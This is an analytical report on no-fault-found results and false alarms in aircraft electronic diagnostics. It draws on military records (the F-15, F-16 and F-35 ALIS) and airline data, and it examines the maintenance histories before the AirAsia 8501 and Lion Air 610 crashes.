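A workshop that cannot tell which of the units that passed its tests are faulty might still estimate how many are. *An economic analysis of false alarms and no fault found events* (Ilarslan, Ungar and Ilarslan, 2016) takes this approach, and Ungar worked through a similar model in detail. Ungar assumed that 60 of every 100 alarms were false, that half of the real faults were intermittent, and that the bench test missed all of those. Ambiguity groups added some healthy units to the removals.

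Ungar counted too many of these extra units. If technicians remove one unit after 90 percent of alarms, two after 5 percent and three after 5 percent, then 100 alarms lead to 115 removals, not the 140 in the paper. With the corrected count, 95 of the 115 units pass, and 20 of those 95 are faulty, or 21 percent, compared with Ungar's 17 percent. The assumed share of false alarms affects the result more than this counting error does. Ungar's examples put it between 40 and 77 percent, and as it rises across that range, the share of passed units that are faulty falls from 35 to 11 percent.

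Measurements have not settled the question. Anderson reported that the company's tester found intermittent circuits in 60 percent of the F-16 radar units it examined, all of which conventional equipment had missed. But the company has a commercial interest in the result, the units may have been unusually troublesome, and not every intermittent circuit causes a failure in flight.

Ungar also discussed a study in which 96 percent of the cruise-control modules that customers had returned to the manufacturer passed the bench test. The study concluded that the test was inappropriate because it did not reproduce conditions in a car. Ungar thought false alarms, including driver mistakes, could explain much of the result. The percentage is compatible with both explanations.

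Ilarslan and colleagues modeled three policies for units that pass, but had not yet validated the model with real data. The workshop can return all the units to service, test them all again under environmental stress, or let a technician choose which ones to repair. In Ungar's version, which assumes that technicians guess correctly two times in three, letting the technician choose was worthwhile for all three example products. But Ungar made an algebra error in calculating the break-even price, which greatly understated the effect of testing costs. With the error corrected, the policy is worthwhile for only one of them, a $3,000 avionics box. Even for that box, Ungar's formulas give a larger benefit from returning every unit to service (about $460 per unit) than from letting the technician choose ($136).

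These formulas leave out the cost of a fault that recurs in flight. For safety-critical products, including it could easily reverse the ranking. Pecht (2002), writing about car electronics, argued that manufacturers should treat every returned unit as a failure unless they can verify another explanation. Manufacturers would then have to investigate many healthy units, but they could no longer dismiss a complaint because of a weak bench test.

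### Why nobody can simply count false alarms

The F-16 contract's limit on false alarms can be enforced only if somebody can count them. Simpson and Sheppard argued that this is impossible without a "thorough postmortem examination" of every maintenance event. A test that finds nothing does not prove there was no fault. They added that, for a new system, only the manufacturer is qualified to do the examination. The manufacturer would then judge whether its own product met the contract.

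Even after a detailed investigation, people can disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Simpson and Sheppard cited a study of more than 22,000 maintenance events on 38 systems that divided "cannot duplicate" results into 12 kinds and classed five as false alarms. Ungar, using a 12-item list from Simpson's earlier work, classed ten as false alarms, including human errors on the flight line and test equipment failures. Ungar also recommended treating a unit that fails only at high altitude as a false alarm if the depot cannot reproduce the failure. This rule may be practical for a depot, but it means counting some real faults as false alarms.

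Simpson and Sheppard recommended that contracts instead limit "cannot duplicate" results and false removals, which maintenance staff already record. They considered the "cannot duplicate" rate an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, apart from alarms that crews ignore. But this works only if crews record the result honestly. If a technician responds to a false alarm by replacing a healthy unit and records a successful repair, the false alarm isn't counted. The false-removal rate can also be wrong, because a workshop that relies on bench results will mistake some units with intermittent faults for healthy ones.

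### How false labels enter the records

*A research study of no fault found (NFF)* (Hockley and Lacey, 2017) reports interviews with more than 70 Royal Air Force maintenance staff from seven aircraft fleets. Their answers suggest that misleading entries are common. Staff believed that NFF was under-recorded, partly because people wrote phrases like "tested satis" instead of using the proper code. Some technicians had no access to an aircraft's fault history and could repeat a part replacement that had already failed to solve the problem. The record would then show another fault as fixed. The interviews explain how false entries arise but do not measure how many there are.

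A technician can also create a false entry while following the procedure correctly. Williams and colleagues found that badly seated connectors caused built-in test to report component failures that had not happened. Replacing a unit normally means disconnecting it and connecting the new one, which could fix a bad connection by accident. The fault does not return, so the technician reasonably records the old unit as the cause. An outcome check would confirm that the repair worked, but not that the old unit was faulty.

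Replacing several units at once causes similar confusion. Khan and colleagues described crews who change three units to get an aircraft back into service quickly when only one is faulty. The aircraft's recovery does not show which replacement fixed it, and the workshop then records the two healthy units as no fault found.

The bench result should correct a false entry if someone matches the two records. But workshops make false entries too. When a unit passes its first test, a technician may replace a component on a guess. Ungar pointed out that the technician will then probably record a repair rather than NFF, since the unit passes afterward whether or not it needed the new component. The flight-line and workshop records then both show a fault that may never have existed.

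False entries do further damage when engineers use the records to train a diagnostic model. In the example of 100 removals, if they label every removed unit as faulty, 40 labels are wrong. If they use the bench results instead, only 16 are wrong, but all 16 are units with intermittent faults labeled as healthy. Since the example contains only 20 intermittent faults, a model trained on these labels will learn to dismiss most of them. Adding more records won't help if the bench keeps missing the same kind of fault.

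Testing the model against the same labels would hide the problem. A perfect diagnostic system would identify all 60 faulty units, yet it would agree with the bench in only 84 of 100 cases. A system that found every hard fault but called every intermittent fault healthy would agree in 96. Engineers who used this score to choose between them would choose the worse one. They can avoid false labels by creating faults on purpose, as Dahiya and Gupta did, but only for faults they can foresee.

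### Faults that nobody checks

Bench results exist only for units that somebody removed. This leads to verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences which cases people check. In medicine, for example, doctors may take tissue samples only from patients whose scans look suspicious. They then confirm few of the cancers the scan missed, so the scan seems to detect a larger share of cancers than it does.

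Suppose the 100 removed units came from a fleet of 10,000, and another 40 faulty units stayed on their aircraft because the built-in test did not report them. The test has then detected 60 of the fleet's 100 faulty units. But every confirmed fault in the workshop's records is one that the test reported, so the detection rate appears to be 100 percent. Pilots' complaints would reveal some of the missed faults, but mainly those with noticeable effects.

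To measure the detection rate properly, the workshop would have to test some units that nobody suspected. With 40 faulty units among the 9,900 still in service, it would have to test about 250 units, on average, to include one faulty one, and more to detect one if some faults were intermittent. Few organizations would willingly take so many working units off their aircraft.

Overrides leave a similar gap. If a technician rejects a diagnosis and leaves the unit in place, there is no bench result to show who was right. Technicians with good judgment will mostly reject wrong diagnoses, so the diagnoses they accept will make the system look more accurate than it is. If an organization later stops technicians from overriding the system because of its good record, a smaller share of the removed units will turn out to be faulty.

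The supply of spares can also affect the records. Hockley and Lacey found that Royal Air Force technicians who lacked the right part sometimes replaced whichever part had a spare in stock. The supply system then registered demand for that part and ordered more of it, but nobody ordered the part the aircraft needed. A model trained on those records could learn to recommend replacing the stocked part.

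## What military maintenance records show

In US military records from the 1980s, workshops found no fault in roughly 25 to 40 percent of the electronic units technicians removed. Both fighters and helicopters had this problem. The Department of Defense later tried to solve it with the F-35, a fighter whose software was supposed to eliminate both false alarms and no-fault-found results. By 2015, however, the aircraft was producing many more false alarms than its requirements allowed.

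### Removals in the 1980s

The figures below come from Gemas's thesis, which cited earlier studies; from Simpson and Sheppard; and from *Maturing Weapon Systems for Improved Availability at Lower Costs* (Dumond, Eden and colleagues, 1994), a RAND report for the Army that draws on RAND's studies of several weapons.

| Source | Equipment | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemas | Aircraft electronics, early 1980s | Removed units that passed the workshop's retest | About 30% |
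| Dumond and colleagues | F-15 radar, mid-1980s | Workshop visits with no evidence of failure | 39% of 1,150 |
| Dumond and colleagues | Apache helicopter's mission electronics, first years in service | Units with no evidence of failure | 25–30% |
| Simpson and Sheppard | Some complex electronic systems, reported in 1992 | "False pulls" | 40% or more |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Simpson and Sheppard described the systems with the worst problems, and "false pull" implies that the unit was healthy, which a passed bench test cannot prove. The Apache figure is an average, and the rate was as high as 50 percent for some of the units that crews removed most often at Fort Rucker, the Army's helicopter training center.

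Gemas pointed out that false removals left bases short of spares and kept aircraft on the ground, because nobody could issue a healthy unit while the workshop was testing it. Technicians also sometimes broke a connector or shorted a circuit board while looking for a fault, so a false alarm could lead to a real failure. Simpson and Sheppard cited studies of the F-16 and the CH-54 helicopter in which troubleshooting took up to half of repair labor hours.

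Simpson and Sheppard cited a study of 22,000 maintenance events that classed five of 12 kinds of "cannot duplicate" result as false alarms. The share of events that were false alarms could be far from five twelfths, because some kinds may have been much more common than others. Simpson and Sheppard also described equations that predicted a system's "cannot duplicate" rate from its design, mainly from the complexity of its signal paths, its predicted failure rate, and its use of parts prone to transients, such as relays and capacitors. The predictions were within 10 percent of the actual rates for two systems set aside as a test.

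Two systems are a small sample, and the only full-scale prediction, for 12 units of a new radar, did not yet have enough field data to be checked properly. But if the equations are roughly right, engineers largely determine the "cannot duplicate" rate before any technician sees the equipment, and better training on the flight line can reduce it only to a limited extent.

### Two radars with opposite problems

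RAND's most detailed evidence came from a program to improve the F-15 and F-16 radars in 1984 and 1985. *A New View of Weapon System Reliability and Maintainability* (Gebman, McIver and Shulman, 1989) describes RAND's work, and Dumond and colleagues later summarized the radar results. Ordinary maintenance records begin when somebody asks for a repair. The RAND team also collected built-in test results and pilots' observations from each flight, so it could see faults that nobody had reported.

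The F-15 radar's built-in test was so unreliable that crews stopped believing it. It indicated a fault on one flight in three, but a technician who replaced the unit it identified would have been right only about a third of the time. In the other cases, the test had identified the wrong unit or there was no fault. It also missed faults on another third of flights. By comparison, the F-16's contract required its built-in tests to trace 95 percent of detected faults to the right unit.

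The F-16 radar's built-in test was much better. When it indicated a fault, a fault existed in at least 95 percent of cases. But the fault often failed to reappear on the ground, and pilots reported only about one in five of the faults that they or the built-in test had noticed. The flight line made a repair for 51 percent of the reported faults, the workshop fixed 68 percent of the radars it received, and the depot repaired 80 percent of the circuit boards sent on to it. Applied to 1,000 faults, these rates give:

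- Pilots report 200 faults.
- The flight line acts on 102 of them.
- The workshop makes a repair in 69 of those cases.
- The depot confirms and repairs a bad board in 55.

Dumond and colleagues concluded that maintenance removed only about 1 fault in 20. This is probably too pessimistic, because a workshop can fix some faults without the depot by reseating a loose board. But even if the depot's step is left out, only 69 of the 1,000 faults are repaired, and technicians never hear about 800 of them. A no-fault-found rate leaves out all 800 because it is calculated only from removed units.

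The F-15 and F-16 radars could both produce a long list of "cannot duplicate" results, but F-15 crews had good reason to doubt the built-in test, while F-16 crews would have done better to trust it more. A supervisor with only the standard records could not have told the two cases apart.

In one example, an F-16's built-in test flagged a radio-frequency unit in its radar on 41 flights over six months. Between July and January, pilots noted radar problems 14 times, including smoke in the cockpit, but on 11 of those occasions they still reported the aircraft as fully mission capable. Technicians replaced the unit after the smoke, and the fault indications stopped for 28 flights before returning. When a pilot eventually complained of false targets, the technicians reran the built-in test on the ground, found no fault and left the replacement unit in place. They did the same after a later complaint.

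The technicians had no access to the history of fault indications from earlier flights. Dumond and colleagues thought it unlikely that the technicians would have left the unit in place if they had seen that history. A list of dates would have been enough to show that the fault kept coming back, even to someone who did not understand the radar.

Pilots sometimes didn't report radar faults because the next mission might not need the radar, a degraded radar could still be usable, or they doubted that maintenance could fix it. Dumond and colleagues found that fault reports for some Army and Air Force electronics more than doubled during the 1991 Gulf War, and attributed this largely to crews caring more about their equipment in combat. That is plausible, but the evidence was preliminary, and heavier use in desert conditions may also have caused more failures.

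### What replacing more boxes achieved

Technicians who did act on a fault often replaced several units to find one bad one. Dumond and colleagues described an F-16 on which crews made 16 replacements of eight kinds of electronic unit in less than three months, when normal rates would have led to two or three. In one day, they replaced five units after a single complaint. They then replaced the radar transmitter four more times, though it may never have been the cause. On the Army's M1A1 tank, 27 percent of removals from the fire control system were part of a similar series of replacements that averaged three units.

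Mechanical equipment was easier to repair. On the flight line, F-16 crews could repair nearly 80 percent of reported faults in the lights and landing gear, compared with about half of those in the fire control system. Anyone can see that a tire is worn, so the technician can check that diagnosis directly.

The F-15 study also found the rogue units described in the previous section, which RAND called "lemons". One signal processor went to the workshop 12 times in three months. Lemons accounted for 382 of the 1,150 workshop visits in the table above, and technicians removed them after an average of four flying hours, compared with 34 for other units. The team identified lemons partly by their frequent removals, so a few may just have been unlucky, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. When engineers examined some of the lemons, they found faults that appeared under heat or vibration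 and that an ordinary bench test could not detect.

The workshop found no evidence of failure on 35 percent of the lemons' visits and 40 percent of the other units' visits, so the bench test was almost useless for telling the two groups apart. The number of visits separated them far better, and the workshop could have counted visits without any test equipment.

Dumond and colleagues recommended fixing diagnostic systems while a weapon was still in low-rate production. Crews would fly it intensively in realistic conditions, engineers would record every anomaly, and the manufacturer would correct the design before building most of the fleet. Dumond and colleagues argued, against some objections, that even a well-designed weapon would need this, because many faults arise from interactions between hardware, software and mission conditions that nobody can fully reproduce beforehand.

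### The F-35's promise

The military began buying F-35s before the ambitious diagnostic system planned for them had matured. In testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Update on the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2015), Michael Sullivan of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, said the military had already bought 179 aircraft with about 40 percent of the development flight tests still to come. It planned to buy another 339 over the next five years.

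The Joint Strike Fighter Program Office's undated slides, *Joint Strike Fighter PHM Vision*, give the reasons for choosing prognostics and health management (PHM). These include the aim to "Eliminate False Alarms", along with "cannot duplicate" and "retest OK" results. Another slide gives the more realistic goal of a "very low false alarm rate". The slides also state that technology was no longer the limiting factor.

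On the aircraft, built-in tests and sensors feed software that compares evidence from related systems before it identifies a part as faulty. Simpson and Sheppard recommended this cross-checking. The software issues a health reporting code for each fault. The pilot sees only what matters immediately, and a portable memory device stores the rest.

After landing, a technician loads the codes into the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), the F-35's maintenance and supply software. ALIS removes codes that engineers have listed as nuisances and turns the others into work orders. One of its modules suggests repairs, another determines whether the aircraft is fit for its missions, and ALIS can also order the spare part. A wrong code can therefore mislead a technician, ground an aircraft or trigger a parts delivery.

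### What the F-35 delivered

The program's data for 2013 to 2015 show how far the system fell short. A "block" is a version of the aircraft's software and hardware. The 2015 figures cover six months.

| Measure | Required | May 2013 | May 2014 | June 2015, Block 2 | June 2015, Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures that the system detected | 98% | 73% | 81% | 73% | 85% |
| Electronic faults traced to one unit | 90% | 77% | 72% | 69% | 72% |
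| Non-electronic faults traced to one unit | 70% | 70% | 79% | 72% | 79% |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 50 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The requirements applied to a mature fleet with 200,000 flight hours, and by late 2015 the F-35 had flown only about 43,400. But the false-alarm rate was not close to its target or moving steadily toward it, and tracing electronic faults to one unit had become less accurate since 2013. The system met only one requirement in the table, the one for non-electronic faults, which fits RAND's finding that mechanical trouble is easier to locate.

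For Block 2, the system detected 73 percent of detectable failures and traced 69 percent of electronic faults to a single unit. If it detected electronic faults at the same rate as other failures, it detected and correctly located about half of them, compared with the 88 percent that the requirements imply.

False alarms were the larger problem. Block 2 aircraft had one every 0.60 flight hours, or about 8,100 over the 4,886 hours they flew in the period. The requirement would have allowed 98. The program counted 16 false alarms for every valid maintenance event, so if each valid event came with one alarm, only about 6 percent of alarms were real. With 98 false alarms and the same number of valid events, about 84 percent would have been real.

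The ratio for Block 3 was far worse, at 1,079 to 1, but it deserves less weight. The reported hours and false-alarm rate imply only about seven valid maintenance events, so a few more would have changed the ratio substantially. The program also listed 1,360 flight hours for both Block 3 and the older Block 1, which may be a mistake. All of the 2015 figures were preliminary, and a review board had not yet confirmed them.

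### The 80 percent figure

The best-known figure on F-35 diagnostics is a claim that 80 percent of the problems ALIS reported were false positives. Maintainers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida gave that figure to visiting members of a House subcommittee in spring 2015, according to the chairman, Michael Turner. During the visit, the members also watched a maintainer work slowly through the pages of ALIS. At a hearing on April 14, Turner worried that crews would become complacent and dismiss real faults, and he asked how many faults the system was missing.

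According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Sean Stackley, an assistant secretary of the Navy, said he did not know whether 80 percent was exactly right but called the problem "very real". Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the F-35 program, also told reporters that day that the aircraft sometimes indicated to maintainers that things were wrong "when they are not", according to Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Executive Officer Defends Fighter's Logistics System Against Congressional Criticism*.

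The 80 percent figure reached the public second hand, with no stated period or number of alarms, and may have been a rough impression. It is still lower than the rate in the program's data. Eighty percent means four false alarms for each real one, while the program counted 16 for Block 2. The maintainers may have been thinking only of the codes they had to investigate after dismissing the familiar ones.

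In a written answer after the hearing, Bogdan defended the requirement of 50 flight hours between false alarms as unusually strict. He compared it with 1.8 hours for the P-8 patrol aircraft and 23 for the F/A-18E/F fighter. But the F-35's measured rate in the table was worse than both. Bogdan expected improvements to make false positives "negligible" by the end of the third quarter of 2017.

Bogdan also cited a January 2015 study that estimated the extra work at one additional maintainer for a squadron of 10 aircraft and 77 maintainers. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the number of alarms unless crews could dismiss most of them quickly. If the squadron flies 250 hours a month, one false alarm every 0.60 hours adds up to about 417. An extra maintainer who works 160 hours a month can spend 23 minutes on each. That may be enough time to rerun a test, but not to remove a unit, install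 a spare and do the paperwork. The estimate also leaves out the workshop's time and the consequences of any real fault that crews dismiss because they expect another false alarm.

### How crews worked around it

F-35 maintainers responded much as F-15 crews had. They reran built-in tests to see whether a code was real, did extra inspections and asked the manufacturer's staff for help. These steps often produced a better diagnosis, but they took time that the automatic system was supposed to save. A rerun on the ground could also miss a real fault.

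In the version of the ALIS software that reached all units in early 2015, the repair library had no troubleshooting solution for about 45 percent of the health reporting codes. If the manuals did not help either and the aircraft could not fly, maintainers had to send a request to a joint team of government and Lockheed Martin staff. A final answer could take from several days to nearly a month.

ALIS sometimes listed an aircraft as ready in one module and unfit in another, because the links between fault codes and essential functions contained errors. Supervisors could override the status in such cases, but the override worked in only one of the two modules. ALIS used the other module to report availability across the fleet, so the fleet's figures could remain wrong even after a supervisor had corrected the aircraft's status on the base.

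Crews also kept records outside the system. ALIS modules showed different figures for how much use each part on an aircraft had received, so maintainers built and ran a separate tracking system. They also made their own templates for maintenance tasks to cope with the amount of data entry. These workarounds kept aircraft flying but left the official record with only part of what the crews knew. Turner noted that ALIS had no spelling check, so a search for a recurring fault might miss a misspelled entry.

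In spring 2015, an Air Force squadron moved three F-35s across the airfield at Edwards Air Force Base in California to practice a deployment. Getting ALIS running at the new site took so long that the aircraft flew for three days without the usual download of fault codes, and the crew had to work without its diagnoses. Most of the work was routine, such as changing tires, and the crew identified and replaced a failed radio without a code. But the squadron had kept the aircraft on the ground for a week beforehand to complete inspections and repairs, so the exercise is weak evidence of how crews would manage during a longer deployment.

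### How the scoring hid failures

The F-35's true false-alarm rate was even worse than the published rate. The program counted a false alarm only when a maintainer signed a work order stating that the reported problem had not occurred. To save time, supervisors regularly canceled codes they recognized as false before there was a work order, so those false alarms were not counted.

Suppose a squadron receives 100 false codes in a week, investigates them all, and records 100 false alarms. A year later, it receives another 100 in a week, but supervisors recognize 60 on sight and cancel them without investigation, so the squadron records only 40. Its false-alarm rate appears to have fallen by 60 percent, although the aircraft is as unreliable as before. If a canceled code had been real, no investigation would have revealed the mistake.

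Repeated repairs could also disappear from the statistics. By fiscal year 2014, the program was re-scoring several attempted repairs of one discrepancy as a single maintenance event. This is reasonable for measuring how often the aircraft breaks, since the attempts all address one fault, but misleading for measuring diagnostic accuracy. If a crew replaces two healthy units before it finds the bad one, the statistics include one event and omit the two wrong diagnoses.

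Counting removals avoids this problem because it includes all three replacements. In the three months to May 2015, the F-35A flew 4.7 hours between removals, 89 percent of its interim goal. The other two variants reached 85 and 79 percent. But Lockheed Martin's contract used a measure that counted only failures caused by design flaws, and on that measure all three variants exceeded their goals. The F-35C reached 154 percent of its goal.

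Wrong diagnoses probably explain part of this difference, because removing a healthy unit counts as a removal but not as a design failure. But ordinary replacements, such as worn tires, also count as removals. The published rate did not separate them from removals of healthy units, so it could not show how often F-35 crews made false removals, which the system was built partly to eliminate.

The program's testing arrangements made the problem harder to study. In 2015, the flight test center that tested new versions of ALIS did not use several modules that squadrons relied on every day, including those for diagnosis, repair advice and work orders. From August 2015 until late summer 2016, Lockheed Martin's failure database did not meet military cybersecurity rules, and government staff could not reach it through their own networks. The joint team that checks maintenance records for accuracy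 held only a few improvised reviews in nearly a year. When regular meetings resumed in September 2016, the team had a large backlog of repairs to classify.

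## What airline maintenance records show

Airlines count how often technicians remove each type of unit and how often a workshop then confirms a failure. Removals have typically outnumbered confirmed failures by about two to one, though the ratio varies widely between models. Some of the difference comes from wrong diagnoses, and some from technicians sensibly removing a unit when they have only minutes to get an aircraft away from the gate.

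### Removals and confirmed failures

The mean time between unscheduled removals is a unit type's total operating hours across the fleet divided by the number of times technicians removed one because they suspected a fault. The mean time between failures divides the same hours by the number of failures a workshop confirmed. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the confirmed-failure ratio, the share of removals that involved a confirmed failure.

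Suppose an airline has 200 aircraft with two radios each, and every aircraft flies 2,500 hours a year. The radios operate for a total of 1,000,000 hours:

- Technicians remove 500 radios, or one every 2,000 hours.
- The workshop confirms 250 failures, or one every 4,000 hours.
- The ratio is 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.5, so half of the removals end as no fault found (NFF).

The ratio can fall without diagnosis becoming worse. If the manufacturer improves the radio so that only 125 fail, and technicians still remove 250 that pass the bench test, total removals fall to 375 but the NFF rate rises from 50 to 67 percent. The number of NFF removals per 1,000 operating hours, which is 0.25 in both years, better indicates whether diagnosis has changed.

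### What the FAA study found

Hogle and Blythe (1982), in *Digital Systems Technical Analysis*, collected such figures from airlines and manufacturers for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The ratio averaged 0.475 across 19 models of digital equipment, and they concluded that technicians removed about twice as many units as workshops found to have failed. The industry had long seen the same proportion in older analog equipment.

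The ratios ranged from 0.22 for a unit that measures the distance to a radio beacon to 0.94 for an inertial navigation unit. But the extremes are unreliable because the two intervals often came from different sets of airlines. For the distance-measuring unit, the removal figure covered 819,000 operating hours and the failure figure only 104,000. Two models that Hogle and Blythe left out of the comparison appeared to fail more often than technicians removed them, which is impossible if both figures describe the same units.

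The comparison is safer where both intervals cover the same number of hours. Six of the models that meet this condition are:

| Equipment | Hours between removals | Hours between confirmed failures | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation receiver | 1,225 | 2,111 | 58% |
| Transponder | 2,095 | 3,826 | 55% |
| Distance-measuring unit | 1,865 | 3,525 | 53% |
| Ground proximity warning system | 4,224 | 6,805 | 62% |
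| Flight data recorder, first model | 1,052 | 2,238 | 47% |
| Flight data recorder, second model | 3,091 | 3,639 | 85% |

Together, these intervals imply 537 confirmed failures in 873 removals, or about 62 percent. Six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The type of equipment seems to matter less than one might expect. The two flight data recorders differ more from each other than the other four kinds of equipment differ from one another. Results for the same model also varied widely between airlines. One ground proximity warning system lasted 885 hours between removals in the worst report and 3,846 in the best. Hogle and Blythe attribute such differences to design and maintenance practices, but their data cannot separate the two.

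According to Hogle and Blythe, airlines had no standard definition of a confirmed failure, and each set its own policy. Some might accept any defect the workshop found, while others might insist on the one the pilot had reported. It was also unclear whether a unit counted as failed if a technician could correct it by turning an adjustment screw.

### Later figures from interested parties

Avionics Magazine asked airlines, repair stations and manufacturers about "no fault found" (NFF) in August 2005. Kirk Weber of Rockwell Collins, which makes aircraft electronics, said that about 35 percent of the equipment coming into the company's workshops was NFF. Weber thought that up to two thirds of these cases were "mis-pulls", in which the airline had removed a healthy unit. The rest were "NFF yet", meaning the fault was intermittent or the standard test had missed it. At the upper end of that estimate,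 100 incoming units would include about 23 healthy ones and 12 faulty ones that had passed the test.

Some airlines gave a higher figure, 40 to 60 percent of all reported component failures. But this included faults that technicians could not duplicate, so it isn't comparable with Weber's.

Manufacturers, who paid for tests under warranty, suspected airlines of replacing parts at random, while airlines complained that manufacturers gave up too easily when bench-testing them. Martin Story, a maintenance analyst at Delta Air Lines, called no fault found (NFF) "a human factors issue more than a technical issue" and described good people removing good units. His comment is more persuasive than most because it went against the airlines' interest.

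These figures are more than 20 years old and the FAA study is more than 40, and aircraft have changed since then. A Honeywell executive told the magazine that the Boeing 777 had brought a "dramatic reduction" in NFF, but gave no number, and Honeywell had supplied equipment for the aircraft. Story expected the Boeing 787 to do better still because it would have fewer replaceable units. With fewer units, one removed at random is more likely to be the faulty one, so the NFF rate could fall even if diagnosis did not improve.

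In July 2005, delegates at the industry's Avionics Maintenance Conference discussed whether they needed common standards for handling "no fault found" (NFF) cases. At the time, airlines could not even agree on when to call a unit "rogue". Some counted three removals in a year, others three in three months, and others any removal after less than 250 hours. The industry later produced guidance on NFF, ARINC Report 672.

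### Why removing a good unit can make sense

A technician at the gate may know that one of two units is faulty but not which one, and further tests would delay the flight. Replacing one unit leaves an even chance that the fault will return, while replacing both should fix it but sends a healthy unit to the workshop. The trade calls replacing both "surrounding" the fault. Jim Saltigerald, a reliability analyst at Air Wisconsin, described the practice to Avionics Magazine, and Honeywell reported that some airlines sent in two or three units for a single complaint from a pilot.

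Suppose that a faulty unit left in place will delay the next flight, that a delay costs the airline $6,000, and that handling one more removed unit costs $1,000. Replacing a unit is then worthwhile whenever the chance that it is faulty exceeds one in six ($1,000 / $6,000). At that threshold, five of every six units the technician removes are healthy, but replacing them is still the correct decision for the airline.

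A warranty lowers the threshold further. If the manufacturer pays for the bench test and the airline's cost falls to $200, it makes sense to replace a unit even if the chance that it is faulty is only 1 in 30. The manufacturer then pays to test 29 healthy units for each bad one. These amounts are invented, and the calculation assumes that a spare is available and works. But it shows why a workshop can receive many healthy units even if nobody has misread a diagnosis.

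Airlines also tolerate such removals because a technician who worries about the NFF rate might leave a faulty unit on the aircraft. Story admitted that technicians had a "gotta change something mentality" but said that airlines did not want them to be afraid to remove parts.

Technicians do remove some healthy units because the diagnosis was wrong. Weber described flight computers that reported a fault when another unit was the cause. Saltigerald added that a maintenance manual could direct a technician to remove a good component. Pilots at Delta also reported failures of a unit that exchanges text messages with the ground when the problem was an outage at a ground station. Hogle and Blythe found that about 40 percent of reported malfunctions in digital equipment for private and business aircraft were related to the installation, so many of those units may have been working properly.

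To tell these cases apart, the workshop needs to know both which unit the machine identified and which units the technician removed. If the machine identified one unit and the technician replaced two, only one of the bench results tests the machine's diagnosis. Honeywell asked airlines to send a copy of the fault report from the aircraft's central maintenance computer, which collects the results of built-in tests. In return, it recertified units for free if they turned out to have no fault. This should produce better records, but it also makes following the computer's diagnosis cheaper than overriding it.

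Airlines can also wait before sending a unit away for testing. A technician who is unsure whether a unit is faulty replaces it and puts the old one on a "hold" shelf, tagged as serviceable. If the aircraft stops reporting the fault, the old unit was probably faulty. If the fault returns with the replacement installed, the cause is probably elsewhere and the airline has avoided an unnecessary bench test. The method can mislead when the fault is intermittent or when replacing the unit has accidentally fixed a loose connector. It also requires somebody to follow the aircraft's next few flights.

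### AirAsia 8501: a fault that kept passing its test

A needless removal wastes money and ties up a spare. A test that passes a faulty system can leave the fault on the aircraft, as happened before two accidents in Indonesia. These two accidents cannot show how often this happens, because investigators examined the maintenance records only because the aircraft had crashed.

On December 28, 2014, AirAsia Flight 8501, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore, crashed into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transportation safety committee, traced the first problem to the rudder travel limiter, which restricts how far the rudder can move at high speed. Two flight augmentation computers control the limiter.

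The airline's records for 2014 listed 23 problems with the limiter, and the problems became more frequent in the last three months. Technicians usually reset a computer, ran a built-in test and closed the complaint when the test passed. On December 19, they entered the recurring fault in the log of deferred defects and closed the entry the same day after another test passed.

On December 25, the warning appeared while the aircraft was preparing to leave Surabaya. An engineer reset the circuit breakers of both computers, and the built-in test passed. The warning returned as the aircraft left the gate again. This time, the troubleshooting manual called for replacing the second computer, and because Surabaya had no spare, the engineer took one from another aircraft. The A320 then flew to Kuala Lumpur and back without trouble.

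Technicians replaced the borrowed computer with a spare from Jakarta on December 26. The next day, the warning reappeared briefly as the aircraft taxied after landing. The technicians reset both computers, and the test passed again. The computer they had removed on December 25 went to a workshop, which could not confirm the fault and returned it to service a month after the crash.

That computer was probably working properly. The fault was in the limiter's electronic module, where investigators found cracked solder on both channels. They concluded that repeated heating and cooling had weakened the solder and that the cracks could intermittently interrupt the circuit. Airbus had begun investigating broken solder in the limiter in 1993 and had since made two improvements, both of which were present in this aircraft's limiter.

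The aircraft's in-flight diagnosis had been useful. The aircraft produced an automatic fault report after each flight, and most of the limiter messages named a flight augmentation computer together with the limiter's actuator. The manual's procedure for those messages ended with replacing the limiter's electronic module if the problem persisted. KNKT found that technicians apparently never considered this step, because the procedure began with the ground test, which always passed.

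The airline's rule for recurring defects applied when a fault came back within seven flights or persisted after three repair attempts in three days. But staff treated a passed test as a successful repair, so they recorded the next warning as a new defect. The airline's maintenance software also left out the automatic fault reports and relied mainly on pilots' entries in the technical log. On December 23, the automatic report listed four limiter faults, none of which appeared in the log.

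Counting the faults in both records would have revealed the problem without any knowledge of the electronics, and should have led technicians to inspect or replace the module. A sister airline, Malaysia AirAsia, already sent the automatic reports to the ground during flight and had specialists examine recurring faults. Its staff could also depart from the manual's sequence to avoid "circling without any solution".

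The limiter fault alone did not cause the crash. According to KNKT, the flight could have continued safely without a working limiter. The warning appeared four times on the last flight, and the pilots followed the prescribed procedure the first three times. After the fourth, one of them probably pulled the computers' circuit breakers, as the captain had seen the engineer do on the ground three days earlier.

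In flight, cutting the power disconnected the autopilot and let the rudder move two degrees. The aircraft rolled 54 degrees to the left before either pilot responded, and their later actions put it into a stall from which they did not recover. The contributing factors KNKT listed included the cracked solder, the airline's analysis of its maintenance data and the crew's actions, but not the built-in test.

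### Lion Air 610: a correct removal and a faulty replacement

The Boeing 737 MAX that crashed as Lion Air 610 in October 2018 had a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor, installed the day before. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes the maintenance before the crash. The aircraft's computer first recorded an out-of-range signal from the original sensor on October 9, and the problem became persistent on October 26. The dates below are in universal time.

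| Date and place | Reported problem | Maintenance | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26, Manado | Captain's speed and altitude readings missing | Ran a self-test and erased the message | Passed |
| October 27, Denpasar | Same | Ran a self-test and erased the message | Passed |
| October 27, Manado | Same, with two trim warnings | After a failed self-test, reset circuit breakers and reconnected plugs | Passed |
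| October 28, Denpasar | Same, with an autothrottle fault | After a failed self-test, reset circuit breakers and replaced the sensor | Passed |
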